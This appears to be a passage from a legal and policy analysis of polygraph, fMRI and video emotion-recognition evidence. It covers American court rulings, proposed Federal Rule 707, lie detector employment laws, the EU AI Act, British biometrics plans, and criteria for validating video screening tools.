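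Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting from Thomas's opinion, thought juries could weigh polygraph evidence like any other. He cited studies that found polygraphs 85 to 90 per cent accurate, and noted that even critics' studies found 70 per cent accuracy. Courts already admitted eyewitness testimony and predictions of a defendant's future dangerousness, which can be less accurate. In one experiment he cited, specialists tried to identify the culprit in each of 20 groups of four people. With inconclusive results counted as failures, the polygraph examiner was right in 90 per cent of cases, a handwriting expert in 85 per cent and an eyewitness in 35 per cent. A fingerprint expert made no mistakes but resolved only 20 per cent of the cases.

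Stevens had a fair point about inconsistency. But the experiment doesn't support using video emotion recognition to scan crowds, because picking one culprit from four people is far easier than picking an attacker from thousands of passers-by.

Stevens also argued that the polygraph fails truthful people more often than it passes liars, so a pass deserves more trust than a failure. For example, if a test fails 90 per cent of liars and 30 per cent of truthful people, and half of those tested are lying, a pass is right 88 per cent of the time and a failure 75 per cent. Scheffer was offering a pass as evidence. A video flag is equivalent to a failure, so Stevens's argument gives less support to a prosecutor who offers a flag as evidence of guilt.

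### Courts that admit some polygraph evidence, and two foreign rulings

Some American courts had already dropped their automatic bans. In *United States v. Piccinonna* (1989), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama cited advances in polygraph testing and a lack of evidence that the results unduly swayed juries. It allowed polygraph evidence if both sides agreed in advance or, under certain conditions, if the evidence was used to support or challenge a witness's testimony. In *United States v. Posado* (1995), the appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states also removed its ban, but stressed that it was not declaring polygraph examinations scientifically valid.

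In 1998, Justice Thomas described New Mexico as the only state that generally admitted polygraph evidence without significant restriction and without requiring both sides to agree. The state's supreme court reviewed the research in 2004 and kept its rule admitting the evidence.

The Supreme Court of Canada excluded polygraph evidence in *R. v. Béland* (1987). Two men accused of conspiring to commit robbery wanted to take polygraph tests to support their testimony. The majority held that admitting the results would break long-standing rules against bolstering one's own witness, and that judges and juries could assess credibility without such help. It expressly did not base its decision on the polygraph's inaccuracy, so Canadian courts might also exclude a more accurate test.

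In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India held that investigators may not force anyone to undergo a polygraph test, a truth-drug interview or a test of brain signals, because forced tests violate the right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty. Unlike the American rulings, the decision restricts what police may do during an investigation as well as what a court may hear. A lawyer could argue that a hidden camera that infers intent also extracts a person's thoughts without consent, but the case concerned suspects and witnesses under investigation, not crowds.

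### The brain scans of Lorne Semrau

The most useful precedent for video systems concerns brain scans. Prosecutors accused Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, of billing public health insurance for costlier services than the doctors had recorded. He said he had acted in good faith. Steven Laken, the head of a lie detection company, tested him with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and concluded that he was generally truthful. The trial court excluded this evidence, and Judge Jane Stranch (2012) upheld that decision for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*.

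Laken reported accuracy of 86 to 97 per cent in studies where volunteers "stole" a ring or a watch and then answered questions in the scanner. Accuracy fell to 71 per cent in a mock sabotage study. The trial court accepted that researchers had tested the theory in the laboratory and that some of the work had passed peer review. But nobody knew the error rate outside the laboratory. No research presented in court showed how the brain responds when someone facing prison answers questions about conduct from years earlier. Semrau was also 63, while the volunteers were between 18 and 50.

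Laken's handling of the tests caused further trouble. The first scan indicated that Semrau was truthful about the billing codes, but a second, about different charges, indicated deception. Laken blamed fatigue, repeated the second test on another day with shorter questions, and got a truthful result. Stranch called this a "best two out of three re-test", and the trial court had wondered what a fourth scan would have shown. With video, repetition works against the person filmed, because each extra camera adds another chance of a false flag.

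Laken dismissed the deceptive result partly because the method had a "huge false positive problem". In one study, it had recognised only 6 per cent of truthful people as truthful. Peter Imrey, a statistician, testified that this did not mean a person with a deceptive result had a 6 per cent chance of being a liar. That chance, the positive predictive value, also depends on sensitivity (the share of liars the test catches) and the base rate (the share of people tested who are lying). If the test caught every liar and half of those tested were lying, a deceptive result would be right about 52 per cent of the time. A legal commentary, *More on Semrau* (2012), found the court's discussion of error rates less clear than it could have been, but welcomed its recognition that one figure is not enough.

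Stranch also questioned whether anyone could test the method on real lies, since only Semrau knew whether he had meant to defraud. The appeals court for the western states had made a similar point about the polygraph in *United States v. Cordoba* (1999), two years after it dropped its automatic ban on polygraph evidence in the same case. Both courts may have been too pessimistic, because documents or other evidence sometimes establish the truth later. The National Research Council proposed a field experiment that would use such cases.

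The court separately excluded the scans under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which lets judges keep out evidence that is much more likely to mislead than to help. The prosecution had no chance to take part in the testing, and Semrau could have kept quiet about a bad result. Laken also could not tell which answers were truthful. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts and acquitted him on nearly all the others. Stranch considered this verdict fully consistent with a finding that Semrau was truthful overall.

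A month before Stranch's ruling, a Maryland judge excluded fMRI lie detection from a murder trial under the Frye standard. He found that the method had not achieved general acceptance, according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*. Neither ruling permanently barred such evidence. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* quotes Stranch as accepting that fMRI, "or even a technology not yet envisioned", might one day become reliable enough.

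### The Daubert factors applied to a video emotion score

Suppose a prosecutor offered a high "aggression" score from a video system as evidence that a defendant had intended to attack someone.

The prosecutor could show that the method can be tested, because researchers can compare its anger scores with other measures of anger. But the defence could answer that Ōkubo and colleagues made this comparison for a product based on Vibraimage and found almost no relationship.

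Peer review would be easier to satisfy, because journals and conferences have published many papers on emotion recognition. But a paper about one program is not evidence about another with different training data, and a judge may discount research that comes mainly from the seller. The government made that complaint about Laken's work.

The prosecutor would probably fail to establish the system's error rate. A judge following Stranch would want to know how often the system flags innocent people and how often it misses attackers in footage like that of the defendant. The published results for Vibraimage and for deception software do not include those figures.

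Polygraph examiners have professional standards for sensors, questions and scoring. A video vendor would need equivalent standards for lighting, camera angle and the threshold for flagging someone, and the operator would have to show that the footage met them.

General acceptance of the method depends on which experts the judge consults. Engineers may agree that software can track a face accurately, while psychologists disagree about what the face reveals. The prosecutor's claim depends on the psychology, and in Scheffer a split among experts was enough to justify a ban on polygraph evidence.

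On present evidence, a judge would have good grounds to exclude the score. Software that only located a punch in the footage would be different, because jurors could watch the punch themselves.

### The current state of Rules 702 and 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had left juries to weigh its reliability requirements. A 2023 amendment therefore made explicit that whoever offers an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets those requirements. The text of the rule would now impose that burden on a company in Laken's position.

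Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but does not clearly cover a witness who simply pressed a button and reports the software's output. In an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. A guard could similarly try to testify that a camera had identified someone as aggressive.

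Furman's committee proposed a new Federal Rule 707, unrelated to the military rule of the same number, to close the gap. It would apply Rule 702's standards to machine output offered without an expert. The committee published a draft in August 2025, and its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Many commenters thought that "machine-generated" covered too much, so in May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to AI. Under the new version, the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to notify the other side.

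Under the accompanying note, judges would ask whether the training data represented the relevant population, whether anyone had validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators had access to it. If nobody could explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result, unless an expert described how the system was trained, and validation studies showed a low error rate. These questions closely resemble the polygraph criteria. The draft also defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so Minkin's denial that Vibraimage is AI would probably not exempt it.

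The rule is not in force and may never be. Furman's committee did not recommend adopting the revised draft, and its parent committee sent the draft back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Rulemakers then planned an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

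Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, but it has exceptions, and courts would still admit some AI statements under them. Furman's committee considers hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

### Polygraph tests outside the courtroom

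These rules apply to evidence offered at trial, and most polygraph results are never offered there. The US Defense Department conducted more than 400,000 polygraph examinations between 1981 and 1997 for counterintelligence, security and criminal investigations. Scheffer argued that the government must therefore consider the test reliable. Thomas replied that using polygraphs outside court differs from using them as evidence at a criminal trial and has less severe consequences. But Kennedy saw "much inconsistency" in the government relying on polygraphs for vital security decisions while attacking their accuracy in court.

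Thomas was explaining why the government's use of the polygraph did not prove it reliable, and the same reasoning applies to an airport's use of a camera. He was not making that point to defend a lower standard for a flag than for trial evidence, though a defender of video screening can cite him in support of one. A traveller pulled out of a queue also lacks the lawyer and the chance to call an opposing expert that a defendant has at trial.

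Probation services in England and Wales use the polygraph to supervise offenders after release. Some sex offenders must take tests as a condition of release, and in 2021 Parliament extended this to some people convicted of terrorism or domestic abuse. The authorities cannot return someone to prison merely for failing a test, but they can do so because of what the person discloses. Prosecutors cannot use the results as evidence in a criminal trial of the person tested.

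American courts have also accepted polygraph testing as a condition of supervision. In *United States v. Johnson* (2006), the federal appeals court in New York upheld it for a sex offender, reasoning that the test gives people an incentive to tell the truth. This argument is about usefulness and depends on an interview in which the person can admit something, so it does not apply to crowd cameras.

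### Whether a flag can justify a stop

Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), American police have needed reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly. They must be able to point to specific facts, though they need less evidence than for an arrest and can combine several weak signs. A judge deciding whether a stop was lawful is generally not bound by the rules of evidence, so an emotion recognition flag could count at that hearing even if it would be inadmissible at trial. In *Bennett v. City of Grand Prairie* (1989), a federal appeals court let magistrates consider polygraph results when deciding whether to issue an arrest warrant.

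Officers must still base suspicion on information they have reason to trust. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Police found him and the gun, but the Supreme Court held the search unlawful because the caller had described the man correctly without giving police any reason to believe the claim about the gun. An unvalidated flag has the same defect. It identifies a person accurately but gives officers no reason to believe the claim about intent, so finding a weapon afterwards would not make the stop lawful.

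The Court has also objected to grounds for suspicion that apply to too many innocent people. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), a drug agent stopped a man at Atlanta airport partly because he had arrived early in the morning, from a city known for cocaine, with only hand luggage. The Court held that these features described a very large number of presumably innocent travellers. The same objection would apply to the system in the airport example, where only one flag in 560 was correct.

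Vendors could find more support in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). The Supreme Court held that a drug dog's alert can justify a search if the dog has performed well in controlled tests, unless the defendant undermines that evidence. But a trainer who hides drugs knows which alerts are correct, and nobody has a comparable way to test for hostile intent.

Sensor alerts are a closer comparison. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car near a reported shooting. Microphones had detected gunfire, and people had called the police. The court relied on all the circumstances together and did not decide whether an alert alone would justify a stop.

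How much a flag adds to other grounds for suspicion depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose an officer's observations already suggest a 10 per cent chance that a man is carrying a weapon. A flag from a system that catches 90 per cent of armed people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of unarmed people would raise this to 67 per cent. One from a system with an accuracy index of 0.60, set to catch half of armed people, would raise it only to about 13 per cent. The increase would be even smaller if the software had reacted to the same nervousness the officer had noticed.

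An unvalidated flag should therefore not count as reasonable suspicion by itself, and an officer cannot know how much weight to give it alongside other evidence. British police also generally need reasonable grounds with an objective basis to stop and search someone. But these rules protect people least in the places where agencies most want to use the technology. American officers can carry out routine searches at airport checkpoints and borders without suspecting anyone in particular, and British counter-terrorism law lets officers question travellers at ports without suspicion.

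## What employment, AI and policing laws require of video screening

Rules on evidence and police stops take effect only after a system has flagged someone, but other laws can apply when a company sells the software or an organisation starts using it. The United States bans most lie detector tests in private employment, the European Union regulates AI according to its intended use, and Britain is preparing a law on police technology. Some of these laws treat certain video systems as lie detectors, but they rarely require proof that a system works.

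### The American ban on lie detectors at work

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private US employers from giving lie detector tests to staff or job applicants. They may not request a test, use its results or punish anyone for refusing one.

Congress defined "lie detector" broadly. The U.S. Code's *§ 2001. Definitions* lists the polygraph, the voice stress analyser and two other devices, then adds "any other similar device" used to give a diagnostic opinion about a person's honesty. A device can qualify without touching the body, whether or not it works. The definition would probably cover a camera system that an employer used to judge whether applicants were lying, but probably not one that scored anger, unless the employer treated anger as a sign of dishonesty.

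Vendors of voice analysis cannot rely on that distinction. Under the rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a system that analyses stress in the voice is a lie detector even if nobody gives an opinion on honesty. The rule does not treat analysis of stress in the face the same way. It also excludes written and oral "honesty" tests, "machine-scored or otherwise", from the definition of a lie detector, as J. J. Keller's *801.2 Definitions* shows. An employer can therefore use software to score an applicant's answers to an honesty questionnaire, but may break the law by using it to score the applicant's face.

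The Act is stricter about cameras than about polygraphs in one respect. An employer investigating a theft can ask an employee to take a polygraph test if it reasonably suspects the employee and the employee had access to the missing property. Some security firms and drug companies can also test applicants. These exceptions apply only to a polygraph, which the Act defines as an instrument that continuously records changes in circulation, breathing and skin conductance. A camera may be able to estimate a pulse, but it does not record skin conductance, so an employer cannot use it as a lie detector even where a polygraph would be lawful.

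The Act limits how employers can use the polygraph under these exceptions, but does not require them to show that it is accurate. The examinee can see the questions in advance and stop the test at any time. Each test must last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner can conduct at most five a day. After a theft, the employer cannot dismiss someone over the result without other supporting evidence. A similar rule for video systems would prevent a guard from acting on a flag alone, which would limit the harm from an inaccurate system without anyone having to measure its accuracy.

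The Employee Polygraph Protection Act does not apply to federal, state or local government employers, so agencies can still screen their own staff. It also protects only employees and job applicants, so it bars a private stadium operator from testing its stewards for deception but not from scanning the crowd.

### Video interviews in the Massachusetts courts

Massachusetts' own ban is broader than the federal one because it includes written examinations and protects applicants for police jobs. According to Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025), it covers tests with the purpose of "purporting to assist in or enable the detection of deception". Under this wording, a device can still count as a lie detector even if it doesn't work. Employers must also print a notice on job applications saying that such tests are unlawful.

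Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job at the pharmacy company CVS in January 2021 and completed a video interview on HireVue's platform. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that he later learned HireVue had analysed the interview with technology from Affectiva, which makes emotion recognition software. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Using New Technology to Vet Job Applicants*, his complaint alleged that the software analysed facial expressions, eye contact and voice, and that HireVue had offered to help with "lie detection" and to "screen out embellishers". Baker did not get the job. In his *Second Amended Complaint*, he said he would have refused the interview if CVS had told him it was a lie detector test.

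CVS asked the court to dismiss only the claim about the missing notice, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). Judge Patti Saris of the federal district court refused in *Baker v. CVS Health Corp* (2024). She found it plausible that Baker took part because he had not seen the notice, which would have "primed him to view the interview more critically". She also held that applicants can sue over a missing notice. The parties settled that July, so the court never decided whether the interview was a lie detector test or whether the software could detect lies. HireVue had announced in January 2021 that it was dropping facial analysis, so the court might also have had to determine what the software measured if the case had gone to trial.

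A later case dealt with the definition more directly. Mozart Saint Cyr sued JPMorgan Chase over HireVue interviews in 2023 and 2024, and Judge Brian Murphy dismissed the lie detector claim in October 2025. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal* quotes the judge as saying the complaint showed only that the interviews "could constitute lie detector tests when used for that purpose". On this reading, the software's capabilities alone do not make an interview a lie detector test, because the employer's purpose also matters. Saint Cyr appealed, and the appeal judges appeared doubtful of his case at a hearing in July 2026, according to Cullen's *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (2026).

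In February 2026 another judge, William Young, allowed a claim that Amazon's Workstyle Assessment was a lie detector test to proceed. HR Dive reports that the applicant cited Amazon's statement that it used "mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", including fabrication. Young did not find that Amazon had broken the law, but his ruling shows that a company's description of an assessment can bring it within the ban, even if the assessment doesn't use a camera.

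Fisher Phillips, which advises employers, therefore tells them to avoid vendors who advertise "deception detection" or "honesty scoring", and to ask their existing vendors to change such language. This advice may discourage unsupported claims, but it may also leave applicants facing the same software under another name, because vendors can change their marketing without changing how the software scores faces.

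Applicants may also struggle to enforce the notice rule. The federal court sent Saint Cyr's notice claim to a state court. In December 2025 a state judge dismissed similar claims against several retailers because the applicants had not shown tangible harm, the reporter Pat Murphy wrote in *Judge* (2025). Applicants who never learn that software analysed their faces will find such harm particularly hard to show.

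### How the EU AI Act classifies video systems

The European Union's AI Act covers far more people than the American employment laws because it also regulates AI that police, border authorities and companies use on the public. It bans some uses and sets extra requirements for providers and users of others, which it labels high-risk.

| Use of the system | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police or border authorities use AI as "polygraphs or similar tools" | High-risk |
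| Anyone uses AI to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data | High-risk, unless banned |
| An employer or school uses AI to infer emotions from biometric data | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| AI predicts that a person will offend, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Banned |

The phrase "polygraphs or similar tools" in the EU AI Act would easily cover a system like iBorderCtrl. The Act would still regulate a system if its developer claimed it detected hostile intent instead of lies, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions. In the United States, the same change of purpose could take a tool outside the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988.

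The definition leaves out software that only reports an obvious expression or movement, such as a smile or a raised hand. Software at a station that reports that someone has raised their arms is therefore not recognising emotion unless it also infers from the raised arms that the person is angry.

The Act's preamble says that a system classified as high-risk may still be unlawful under other European or national laws, such as those on polygraphs and on systems that detect emotional states. It also describes emotion recognition as having limited reliability, lacking specificity and generalising poorly, the same three criticisms that Barrett and colleagues made in 2019. Even so, the Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education.

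#### Fixed equations and preparatory flags

The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Viktor Minkin claims that Vibraimage uses transparent equations and not AI. If those equations were fixed rules written by people, Vibraimage might fall outside the Act, even if its output concerned a person's intentions. That defence would be weaker if the developers trained the algorithms on human data, as the manager at the Japanese distributor told Wright they had. A regulator would have to see how the software was built before deciding.

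A system that scores each passer-by for hostile intent would probably remain high-risk even if it only referred people to a guard who made every decision. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only preparatory work, but never those that profile people, which in EU law means using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects such as their behaviour. The Act does exclude systems used solely for national security, so an intelligence service could use the same software without meeting the high-risk rules that a border authority would have to meet.

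#### Workplaces and predicted crimes

The workplace ban has applied since February 2025. Under European Commission guidance from that month, the ban covers recruitment, and its safety exception is for protecting life and health but not property, so an employer could not use it to look for thieves among its staff. A nuclear power company that wanted to vet employees with Vibraimage, as some have in Japan, would have a stronger safety argument, but would still have to follow the high-risk rules once they applied.

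Under the same guidance, the workplace ban does not cover a shop or bank using cameras to judge whether a customer is about to commit a robbery, as long as the system does not track employees and there are sufficient safeguards. Airports and stadiums have staff in almost every crowd, so an operator would need a way to exclude employees from the analysis.

The ban on predicting crime could reach further. A system that flags a stranger as a likely attacker from head movements seems to predict an offence by profiling alone. The ban does not apply when AI supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, but there are usually no such facts when a camera screens a crowd. A vendor could answer that the system detects a present intention and does not predict a crime, and courts may have to decide whether that argument exempts crowd screening. Lawmakers also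 listed police lie detectors and emotion recognition as high-risk, which the vendor could cite as evidence that they did not mean to ban all such tools. That would not exempt crowd screening, because police could still use the tools on a suspect in an existing investigation, where the exception might apply.

### The accuracy evidence a high-risk provider must produce

The provider of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance for its intended purpose. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. The technical file must contain signed test reports and describe the system's accuracy for the particular groups the provider intends it to be used on. These duties cover some, but not all, of the criteria drawn from the polygraph research.

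| Criterion | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|
| Defined target | A stated intended purpose |
| Independent ground truth | Records of where data came from and what they are assumed to measure, but no rule that labels be independent |
| Reliability | Consistent performance, but no repeat test of the same person |
| Tested theory | Documented assumptions, but no evidence that they are true |
| Accuracy in the intended setting | Data suited to the place, people and use |
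| Error counts at the real base rate | No specific requirement |
| Resistance to countermeasures | Protection against outsiders who exploit the system's weaknesses, which may not include a traveller controlling their expression |
| Incremental validity | No requirement |

A declared accuracy figure could be misleading without the base rate. The system in the airport example would classify 95 per cent of all travellers correctly, so its provider could truthfully declare 95 per cent accuracy even though only one flag in 560 was right. An authority could object that this was the wrong measure for the purpose, but the Act does not itself require the provider to state how many flags will be correct.

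Who assesses compliance also depends on the category. The provider of a "polygraph or similar tool" assesses its own compliance. A provider of emotion recognition can do so only if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise an outside body must do the assessment, and that body is a public regulator when police or immigration authorities will use the system. A product that belongs in both categories should presumably meet the stricter requirement, but the difference gives a vendor a reason to describe its software as a lie detector, whereas in Massachusetts a vendor has a reason to avoid that description.

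The public will see little of this evidence when police or border authorities use these systems. Providers must register such systems in a part of the EU database that only the Commission and certain regulators can read. Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, unless the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

The high-risk requirements are not yet in force. An amending law postponed them for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, before the original deadline. The bans on workplace emotion recognition and crime prediction remain in force.

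The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the start date, unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A police force could therefore buy a video system in 2027 and use it for more than two years before the provider had to meet the accuracy requirements.

### Britain's planned framework

The Home Office consulted on police use of biometrics from December 2025 to February 2026. The consultation focused mainly on facial recognition but also asked about "inferential" tools. According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office said emotion detection algorithms could "help police spot behaviour associated with criminal activity" or identify people at risk of suicide. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, wanted the framework to cover tools that infer emotions, intentions or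 actions because they could significantly affect privacy and civil liberties.

The government replied on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a law covering "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies", with specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies. A new independent body will check compliance and enforce standards. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the response also says systems should be properly evaluated, based on sound science and kept under review. If that principle became binding, it would come closer to the polygraph criteria than anything in the American employment laws, because a vendor would have to defend the inference from a face or movement as well as the software.

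According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), if a police force failed to comply, the new watchdog could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop it using a technology. Police technologies would also need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. But a system can be unbiased without being valid. A program that flagged one passer-by in 20 at random would flag every group at the same rate, but its flags would not help police identify suspects.

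Some of the proposed safeguards suit facial recognition much better than emotion detection. For example, the government wants police to use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. A system designed to detect hostile intent doesn't use a list of wanted people, so that limit could not apply to it.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November but said they lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would determine "the efficacy and acceptability of individual technological applications". For emotion detection, this may be the most important question in the framework. A watchdog that could demand trials before approving a system would roughly match what Oswald and colleagues proposed. If each police force judged efficacy for itself,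 it could again rely on the supplier's assurances.

Webster also asked how the authorities would enforce the separate code planned for businesses, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources and expertise. The code matters because stadiums and shopping centres often employ private guards. The government plans to put the framework in a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced in Parliament when he made his statement. The bill's definitions will determine whether the duties for facial recognition also cover emotion detection and polygraphs, and Webster wants Parliament to be able to add technologies later.

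#### Duties that already apply

British police already have some duties to check such software. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that the force still had to meet its own duty under equality law. A force using emotion recognition would have the same duty to look into discrimination, but that duty would not require it to check whether the software can detect aggression.

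Data protection law gives biometric data special protection only when someone uses it to identify a person, so data from software that scores an anonymous passer-by's emotions may not qualify. Ordinary duties, such as using data fairly and assessing serious risks in advance, can still apply. In 2022 the British data protection regulator said it had yet to see any emotion analysis technology that met data protection requirements.

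The closest existing British model for a duty to validate is the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code, which requires laboratories and police units to validate the methods it covers before using them in criminal cases. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the Home Office proposed building the new watchdog partly on that regulator's role. If the watchdog kept this approach and applied it to live screening, a police force would have to show that its method worked before using it on the public.

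### Bans, paperwork and proof

A ban is the easiest of these approaches to apply when the use is clear. European law forbids scoring schoolchildren's emotions in class even if the scores are right, so nobody has to measure the system's accuracy, and the ban still applies if the system improves. The Tony Blair Institute objects that banning emotion recognition outright would probably prevent beneficial uses as well as protecting rights. Limiting the ban to particular settings partly answers this objection, but people are then protected only in those settings. For example, European law forbids an airport from using emotion recognition on cleaners but allows it, under conditions, on passengers.

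Documentation is more useful for systems that the law permits, because regulators can inspect it. The AI Act also requires tests and an appropriate level of accuracy, but "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. One regulator could reasonably refuse a deception detector that performs close to chance, while a more lenient one could accept it as long as the instructions stated its low accuracy and a person reviewed every flag.

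A duty to prove validity would put the burden on the vendor or agency, which can run trials, instead of on the person stopped. It would cost more and could delay a useful system while researchers collected enough evidence. For rare events such as terrorist attacks, there may never be enough observed cases to measure sensitivity directly. Legislators would then have to either forbid claims to detect attackers, or accept evidence about a more common target, such as concealed weapons, and limit the system's use to that target.

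## The validation a video screening tool would need before use

A law that required vendors or agencies to prove that a video system works would also have to define adequate proof. In 2003 the National Research Council recommended independent scientific evaluation of any technique for detecting deception before an agency relies on it. It expected entrepreneurs to offer many such techniques and oversell them, particularly by presenting good results from one sample of people as proof that a technique works in general.

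All eight criteria from the polygraph research apply to video, but the requirements for five of them differ when the people filmed have answered no questions.

### The eight criteria applied to video

| Criterion | How it carries over | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined target | Adapted | A written definition of an act or object that a search or an observer can confirm |
| Independent ground truth | Adapted | Planted role-players whose task the researchers know, and searches that do not depend on the flag |
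| Reliability | Stricter | The same result for one person from different cameras at the same moment, and on repeated passes |
| Tested theory | Unchanged | Experiments in which the score rises with the claimed state and not with heat, hurry or pain |
| Accuracy in the intended setting | Stricter | A trial at a working site that supplied none of the training data |
| Error counts at the real base rate | Unchanged | The expected number of innocent people flagged for each real target |
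| Resistance to countermeasures | Adapted | Tests with role-players who have practised against a copy of the software |
| Incremental validity | Unchanged | More targets found than guards find without the software, for the same number of stops |

Polygraph questions name an act, however vaguely, but crowd cameras are used without questions, so the agency has to define what the tool should detect. "Hostile intent" is an unsuitable target because nobody can confirm it at the time, whereas a search can show whether someone is carrying a concealed weapon through a checkpoint. The narrower target also limits what the vendor may claim, because a system that finds people carrying weapons may be useless for finding someone who is studying the checkpoint for an attack next month.

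Polygraph researchers struggled to establish who had lied because test results influenced who confessed. Researchers testing video tools can avoid this problem by hiding the tool's flags from the guards. But real attackers are too rare to study, so researchers have to plant people whose task they know.

Reliability is harder to show for video because the result also depends on the camera, its angle and the light. A traveller's mood may change from day to day, so different scores on different days do not prove that a system is unreliable. Filming the same person with two cameras at the same moment is a better test, because if only one camera's footage produces a flag, the person's mood cannot be the reason.

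The criterion of a tested theory applies to video tools unchanged. The National Research Council wanted agencies to ask, among other things, how a truthful person might produce a false positive on any new technique. To answer the equivalent question about an aggression score, a developer could provoke some volunteers, make others hurry upstairs and leave others in a hot room, then compare the scores. The developer would also need separate evidence that the provoked volunteers were angry. A developer who claims only to find people with weapons can rely more on trials.

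The committee already expected any computerised scoring system to perform well on people whose data had not been used to build it. Video software also needs testing on footage from a different place, so that it cannot rely on accidental features of the original footage, as programs seem to have done with the courtroom clips.

The base-rate calculation is the same for any sensor. Developers only have to include everyone in it, so that an armed person whose face the software could not read counts as a miss.

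The countermeasures people can use against video screening differ from those they can use against a polygraph. Someone who obtains a copy of the software can rehearse in front of a webcam until their score falls, and anyone can hide part of their face by wearing a cap or looking down at a phone. The National Research Council warned that a test's accuracy can look impressive if nobody in the trials used an effective countermeasure.

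The natural test of incremental validity is to compare the tool with guards who make the same number of stops using their own judgement. Random selection is a useful second comparison because it costs almost nothing to develop and treats everyone alike.

### Why a face match is easier to validate than intent

Police face matching in Britain already undergoes tests that meet several of these criteria. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, reports a test of software that compares passing faces with a watchlist. The test used recordings made in 2022 at five police deployments in London and Cardiff, where 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets joined the crowds. Each volunteer was asked to walk past the cameras ten times, wearing a numbered badge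 that staff scanned to log each walk.

The laboratory ran the software on these recordings twice. In one run, the volunteers' photographs were on the watchlist, and the software recognised them 89 per cent of the time at a threshold that police have used. In the other, their photographs were removed, so any alert for a volunteer was false. The laboratory estimated that a watchlist of 18,000 photographs would produce about one false alert for every 5,700 people passing. This result could be judged against police guidance, which suggests a rate below one in 1,000.

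The tests followed ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for measuring and reporting the performance of biometric systems. A trial of video emotion recognition could use the standard's methods for recording attempts and counting errors. It would need a different source of ground truth, because researchers can't control whether a person has hostile intent the way the laboratory could change a volunteer from a target to a non-target by deleting a photograph.

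A volunteer on a test watchlist is about as recognisable as a wanted person who makes no effort to hide, whereas a volunteer pretending to be an attacker may behave very differently from a real one. A person's identity stays the same, so researchers can repeat the test whenever they like. After a real alert, an officer can check the person's identity.

### Requirements that the polygraph record did not raise

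Tests of face matching also point to requirements that polygraph researchers rarely had to consider, such as freezing the software version. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the program that British police use to search photographs in the Police National Database. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the vendor had released that version in 2020 and updated the product several times since. The test was relevant because police were still using the old version, but its results may not apply to newer ones. Good results for a newer version would not have shown that the police's version was accurate.

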